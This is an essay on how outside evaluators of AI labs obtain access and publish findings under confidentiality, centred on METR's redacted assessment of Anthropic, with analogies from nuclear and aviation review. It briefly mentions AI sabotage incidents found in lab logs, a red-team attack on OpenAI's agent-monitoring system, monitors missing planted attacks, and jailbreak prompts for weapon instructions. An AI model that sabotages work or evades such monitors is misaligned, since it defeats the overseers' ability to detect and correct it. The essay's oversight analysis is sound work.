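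A reviewer can sometimes use access to measure how much everyone has missed. Suppose a lab searches its logs for sabotage and finds 20 incidents. An evaluator searches the same logs with its own methods and finds 15, of which 10 were already on the lab's list. The evaluator has found half of the lab's incidents. If it found half of all the incidents, its 15 imply a total of about 30:

*total* ≈ (*lab's finds* × *evaluator's finds*) ÷ *finds in common*

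The two searches found 25 different incidents, so about five probably remain. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams search for the same keywords, they will miss the same incidents and the estimate will be too low. An evaluator who receives only the lab's list of 20 can't make this estimate, even with extensive supporting documents.

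Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

### Access by law

Anthropic and OpenAI can withdraw the access they have granted. The European Commission's AI Office does not need their consent, but the AI Act sets conditions. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model only if it can't tell from the documents it has gathered whether the company is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives.

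METR's team at Anthropic can talk privately with staff, a form of access that the AI Act's provisions on evaluating these models do not mention for European officials.

The Digital Services Act gives a right of access to researchers who work for neither the regulator nor the company. Since October 2025, they have been able to apply to a national regulator for internal data from very large platforms and search engines. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or children, or the company's efforts to reduce those risks.

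If the regulator approves a request, the company has to provide the data. The company can ask for a change to the request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. Facebook had no such duty when it kept Social Science One's researchers waiting. The Commission has also shown that it will enforce researchers' rights. It fined X partly for obstructing their access to public data.

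This right could soon help people who study AI, now that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine. A university team might ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT gave users false information about voting, then compare the answer with the company's published rules. The team would find it much harder to use the same law to check a claim about sabotage during training, because such sabotage has little to do with the risks of a search engine.

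### Britain's Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre combined company funding with government control. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened it in Banbury, England, in 2010 to reassure the British government about Huawei equipment in the country's networks. The centre's staff were Huawei employees who held British security clearances and could examine the company's source code.

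A parliamentary committee criticised the arrangement in 2013 because Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then gave GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, a leading role in appointing the centre's senior staff. From 2014, a board chaired by a senior GCHQ official oversaw the centre's work and published an annual report. Auditors also checked each year whether the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters.

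By 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment. A year later it found no material progress on the problems it had raised. In one version of the software for a mobile base station, the centre had found 70 full copies of four versions of the same encryption library, so a flaw in the library would be very hard to fix in every copy. Britain's cyber security agency blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had planted them.

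The centre also struggled to confirm that British networks were running the source code it had inspected. Reviewers of AI labs have the same problem whenever a lab deploys a different version of a model from the one they tested.

Company funding evidently did not stop the centre from criticising Huawei. The government controlled the oversight and could keep Huawei out of the market, which was probably also why Huawei allowed such deep access. But Huawei did not quickly fix the engineering problems the centre criticised. In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions would force the company to change its suppliers and make its products harder to assess.

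A similar centre could give cleared staff access to a lab's weights, training code and records, under a government-led board. But keeping such a board critical of a domestic lab would be harder, because the American government wants American labs to succeed, while British officials had little reason to protect Huawei's reputation.

### Researchers who test without permission

Researchers outside these arrangements can still test public products, but doing so may break the lab's terms. For example, someone testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime has to ask it to, which the terms may forbid. A company can close researchers' accounts, and it can also block the requests that would reveal problems, as Stanford's HAI institute noted after reviewing the policies of seven major AI companies.

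Researchers also risk lawsuits. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, reported in 2024 that they could face claims for infringing copyright, breaking contracts or getting around a company's controls. Some respondents to its consultation wanted a **safe harbour**, a rule that protects researchers from liability if they act responsibly.

Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But the policy does not stop a company from suing, and a study of political bias may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control over their platforms rather than from the copyright rule.

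A useful safe harbour would have to protect researchers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes a promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing private data. The promise appears alongside a commitment to give selected evaluators access, so it may not protect a researcher who never applied for access.

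Brundage and colleagues want protection to depend on whether the researcher follows established good practice. That seems fair, because otherwise anyone caught extracting weapon instructions could claim to be doing research. But the rules need to be simple enough to follow without a lawyer, because the people most likely to test without permission are students and small academic groups, who can't hire one.

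### Which funding models bring access

A reviewer hired by the lab gets access through its contract, but only to what the lab agrees to share and only while the contract lasts. The law that creates an inspectorate also gives it access. An ombudsman can get access the same way, though mostly for the case it is investigating.

Levies, research grants and donations pay for reviewers but do not give them access to a lab's records. This is fairly simple to fix for a levy, because legislators can require the companies that pay it to admit the reviewers it funds. A research council could use a system like the EU's for vetted researchers, with a regulator approving each access request so that the lab cannot pick friendly reviewers.

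Donors have the least leverage over labs. Only a law or a customer could guarantee METR's access at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for hospitals and defence. A lab that wanted those contracts would then have to give an auditor access, whoever paid for the audit.

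## Confidentiality and the right to publish

A reviewer who has seen a lab's records may still need the lab's permission to describe them. Labs usually grant access on condition that they can remove confidential material from the published report. Some of that material should stay secret, but the person who decides what counts as confidential normally works for the lab.

### Reasons for secrecy

Labs and governments have several reasons to keep evidence secret, and each one justifies hiding it from different people for a different length of time.

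Some details are dangerous to publish. If a prompt reliably gets bioweapon instructions out of a model, only the people who can fix the fault should see the prompt. It should stay secret for as long as anyone can run a model it works on, which could be forever if the model's weights are public. A weakness in a lab's monitoring software needs to stay secret only until the lab has fixed it.

A trade secret is information that a company keeps from its competitors. Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples. Keeping a training method from competitors is a good reason to cut it from a public report, but a poor reason to hide it from a regulator or from an evaluator bound by contract. The need for secrecy also expires, because a method loses most of its value once rivals have found it themselves, which in AI may take only months.

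Customers' privacy has no such time limit, and it applies to almost everyone, often including the reviewer. But it rarely stops a reviewer from publishing a conclusion. For example, the reviewer can report that a model gave dangerous advice in 40 conversations out of a million without quoting any of them.

When information bears on national security, the government usually decides whether it stays secret, and the lab can't waive the restriction. Only people with a security clearance can see the material. Governments may also want to keep embarrassing information secret, but a 2009 US executive order forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment or conceal violations of the law.

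Embarrassment doesn't justify withholding findings from anyone, but a lab never has to give it as a reason, because embarrassing findings tend to include confidential details. If a monitor missed 40% of planted attacks, for example, the lab can claim that publishing the figure would compromise security, and for a few weeks that may be true.

### METR's assessment of research acceleration

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the hardest test of these reasons so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

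Anthropic gave METR internal measurements of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning, and of the computing power used for each. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not get to try the unreleased models itself and, as Brinsa notes, had not asked to.

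METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tried to explain why. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

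AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding may matter more than the estimate of the current pace to a government deciding how urgently to act. But it is one of the hardest to check because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

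Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its benchmark analysis, the results of informal staff polls, and some remarks from interviews. It could not discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in how efficiently a lab turns computing power into a better model), or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

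In the public part, METR's estimate fell from 1.9 times the earlier pace to 1.4 times when it added models from other developers to its benchmark analysis. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Outsiders might have been able to tell which explanation was more likely if they had seen the missing figures on algorithmic progress. Without them, readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

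Anthropic said it made the redactions because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, conceded that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason. He added that the company had a commercial interest in keeping the material private.

This is a better argument than the usual one about trade secrets. The assessment is about the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and publishing how to do this would add to that danger. But the argument is much stronger for withholding methods than for withholding measurements. A rival who learns that Anthropic's training has become, say, three times as efficient still doesn't know how to copy the improvement, though the figure might encourage the rival to try. Anthropic also has both commercial and safety reasons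 to make the same cuts, so an outsider can't tell which reason led to a particular cut.

Secrecy also makes it harder for labs to learn safety practices from each other. Cotra argues that labs learn about each other's work mostly through publications, because sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. In Cotra's experience, researchers at AI companies read other companies' risk reports to see how they handle practical problems such as monitoring, but the reports contain too little detail to help much.

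Anthropic also withdrew a whole topic partway through the review, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this. Dropping a check can hide more than a redaction does, because the reviewer never sees the evidence. METR was at least able to tell readers about the dropped check, whereas a company could have withdrawn from METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report without readers knowing.

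METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised these ones anyway, though fairly mildly.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up the result as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but left out METR's wide range of uncertainty and the limit to well-specified tasks.

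### Who controls the text

The labs' other agreements with evaluators divide control of the text differently.

| Review | Who decides | What the lab may remove | Whether the reader is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Anthropic | Any non-public information | Yes. METR can disclose redactions and say whether its findings depended on them |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic | Any part of the text, or all of it | The published review disclosed the veto, but a vetoed review would never have appeared |
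| METR's summary for the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | Anthropic edits, METR signs off | Any wording, if METR accepts the change | The reader sees the agreed text |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, due in 2027 | OpenAI requests redactions, and decides whether to attest to what staff say | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Yes. Apollo can explain the effect of redactions and say when OpenAI declines to attest |

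The veto is the worst of these terms, even though Anthropic did not use it. Anthropic has since accepted better terms for METR's embedded team. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analyses.

METR has some protection in the system card summary, since it can refuse to sign. But refusing is a drastic response to one softened sentence, and a reviewer under time pressure will probably accept several small changes that it would not have made itself.

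Apollo's agreement is the only one in the table that rules out a bad reason for redaction. This is an improvement, but someone has to apply the rule, because OpenAI could describe an unfavourable figure as confidential and might sincerely believe that it was.

The rule on **attestation**, a formal statement by OpenAI that something is true, is more unusual. Apollo can publish information from its conversations with employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to attest to it. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says that if OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

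OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting this rule, since employees can be wrong and a casual remark at lunch shouldn't become a published finding. But to request an attestation, Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what it heard. If only four engineers work on that monitor, their manager can easily guess who talked. OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, some of whom had dealt with outside evaluators, so an engineer might prefer not to mention the monitor at all.

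### How METR guards what it knows

A lab will share more with an evaluator that can keep a secret. In February 2026, METR described how it tries to do this. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to visible only to people on a particular project. The levels cover METR's relationships with labs and its funding as well as technical secrets.

When a lab lends METR an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating the model can see what it writes, and they work in their own private copy of METR's code.

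The rules cover ways of leaking that a newcomer might not think of. The name of a calendar event can appear on the screen outside a meeting room. Confirming that METR does not have access to one model helps a listener work out which one it does have. Staff can also reveal confidential information by betting on public prediction markets where they have inside knowledge. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

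METR also has an outside security certification, SOC 2 Type I. For this certification, an auditor checks whether an organisation has suitable controls on a given date, but not whether they work over a longer period. METR increased its security spending after the two attacks in spring 2026, which it considered near misses.

One rule limits criticism by requiring staff to base comments about labs on public information and avoid sweeping statements, such as that no lab is close to some capability, except in official communications. This is sensible because a well-informed person's offhand remark can reveal a secret. It also means the outsiders who know most about frontier labs have to be unusually careful in public debate about them.

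### Protected evidence in air accidents

Air accident investigators depend on frank answers from people who may have made a fatal mistake. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on international civil aviation therefore restricts the use of witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and some similar records for anything other than accident investigation. A country can release them only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to that investigation and future ones. Investigators still publish their explanation of the accident, including protected material where it is relevant. The airline and the manufacturer may comment on a draft but can't remove material from the report.

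A British case shows how this balancing works. In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham and killed eleven people. The police asked the High Court for some of the accident investigators' records. In 2016 the court let the police have film from cockpit cameras but not the pilot's interviews with investigators, because it thought people would be less open with investigators in future if the police could obtain their answers.

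American investigators disclose more. The National Transportation Safety Board usually publishes a large file of factual evidence, often including interview transcripts. It cannot legally publish cockpit recordings, but it can release transcripts of the relevant parts. A federal law keeps the board's final reports out of lawsuits for damages. Restricting how material can be used, as this law does, is sometimes a good substitute for keeping it secret.

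In both countries, the protection mainly helps the witness and the investigation. Apollo's attestation rule gives the employer control over what the witness said. A rule closer to aviation's would let Apollo report an unnamed employee's account, marked as unconfirmed. It would also forbid OpenAI to look for the source or discipline anyone for an honest answer. OpenAI could publish a denial alongside the account.

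### Confidential peer review in nuclear power

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a US commercial reactor belongs to it. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends a couple of weeks at each site. The team watches people work, writes a report and grades the plant.

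The public sees neither the report nor the grade. But INPO tells the industry's chief executives at a private meeting how the plants compare, and the industry's insurer uses the grades in setting premiums. A badly run plant therefore costs its owner money and embarrasses its chief executive in front of peers whose opinion matters.

Secrecy makes it easier for plant staff to admit a bad habit to a visiting engineer, who may have had the same problem at their own plant. American reactors have also become much more reliable. Since the early 2000s they have produced about 90% of the electricity they could at full power, up from less than 60% around 1980. Regulation and ownership changed over the same period, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed.

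Because of this secrecy, people outside the industry can't find out a plant's grade, even if they live near it. A campaign group spent years trying to obtain safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them.

Private criticism also failed at Peach Bottom, the plant where operators slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to change, according to Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The top executives left only after the NRC had shut the plant in 1987 and INPO had taken its complaints to the company's board. INPO's secret reviews probably work as well as they do because a public regulator can close a plant that ignores them.

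AI labs would find it harder to review each other. In 1979 most American power companies were local monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other their methods, and an accident at one plant could ruin them all. An AI catastrophe would also hurt every lab, but labs compete for the same customers and staff. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep it from other developers, so it would be unlikely to invite Google's engineers to read the original.

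Even if labs could overcome this, INPO's reviews are meant to help a plant improve, whereas an adversarial review of a safety claim is supposed to help people outside the company decide whether to believe the claim. A secret report can't help them because they can't read it.

### Four remedies for redaction

**A neutral judge** could read the full report and rule on each redaction, much as the High Court did with the Shoreham records. METR has done a modest version of this. For Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR saw the drafts with and without redactions and commented publicly on the company's decisions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the redactions again. But METR could only comment, and it depends on Anthropic for access.

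In the acceleration assessment, a judge might have upheld the cuts to details of Anthropic's methods but asked for a rounded figure on algorithmic progress. The judge would need to know which details would help a rival, and most people with that knowledge work for a lab or used to. A judge would also tend to be too cautious, because they would be blamed if a published detail helped a competitor, but not if a cut hid a danger the public never heard about. The terms should therefore require the lab to justify each cut within a fixed number of days, with the passage staying in the report if it doesn't.

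A judge can't rule on evidence that a lab leaves out without marking the gap. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR explains that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, which Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

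**A full version for a cleared panel** would let a few more people check the reviewer's reasoning. Britain already uses a security-cleared reviewer for terrorism law. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* reports that METR suggested a similar arrangement in 2025, in which government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries would receive information that the public could not. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full acceleration report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

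A panel would be most useful where the evidence is ambiguous, as it was here. Three statisticians with no ties to METR or Anthropic might have put AI's share of the acceleration at 50% instead of 80%, and the public would have learned a lot from the disagreement. If they had agreed with METR, the public would have had another opinion to trust but still no evidence. Each panelist also adds some risk of a leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of a leak from a panel of ten is nearly 10%. A panel should therefore be small and exclude anyone about to join a rival lab.

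**Publication after a delay** suits information that needs to stay secret only for a time. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, attacked the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in versions of the system from 21 July or earlier, so the public learned about them roughly three months later. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but that METR has not verified this.

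Choosing a delay for the acceleration evidence is harder. Faster progress makes a training method obsolete sooner, which is a reason for a short delay, but it also makes the evidence useless for policy sooner. With a year's delay, the redacted material would come out in November 2027, too late to inform decisions about the models of 2026. Brinsa makes the related point that if a model is helping to build its successor, oversight has to happen in the period before disclosure.

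Late publication would still help, because reviewers would be less likely to leave out something damaging if they knew that other scientists would read the evidence in a year and might catch the omission. The contract should set the publication date, so that the lab has to argue for an extension instead of the reviewer arguing for release. Dangerous details, such as a working method for getting weapon instructions out of a model, would need a permanent exemption.

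**Requiring reviewers to say what is missing**, and how it affects the conclusion, is the easiest remedy. Reviewers already do this voluntarily. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. None of them had affected METR's conclusions. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it noted this in the text.

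Readers would learn more if reviewers also had to say whether the hidden evidence raised or lowered their estimates. A reviewer could publish two estimates, one based only on the evidence in the public report and one based on everything it saw. If the first were 1.6 times the old pace and the second 2.1 times, readers would know that the private evidence raised the estimate, and roughly by how much, without seeing any of it. At the moment they have to guess. Mowshowitz, for example, takes METR to be implying that its real case is stronger than the one it could publish.

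The duty should also cover checks that the lab cancelled and evidence that it only summarised. A lab might object that a precise enough description would reveal the secret, and METR's experience suggests that this is sometimes true. In those cases, the reviewer could describe the missing evidence more vaguely in public and give the exact description to a judge or panel.
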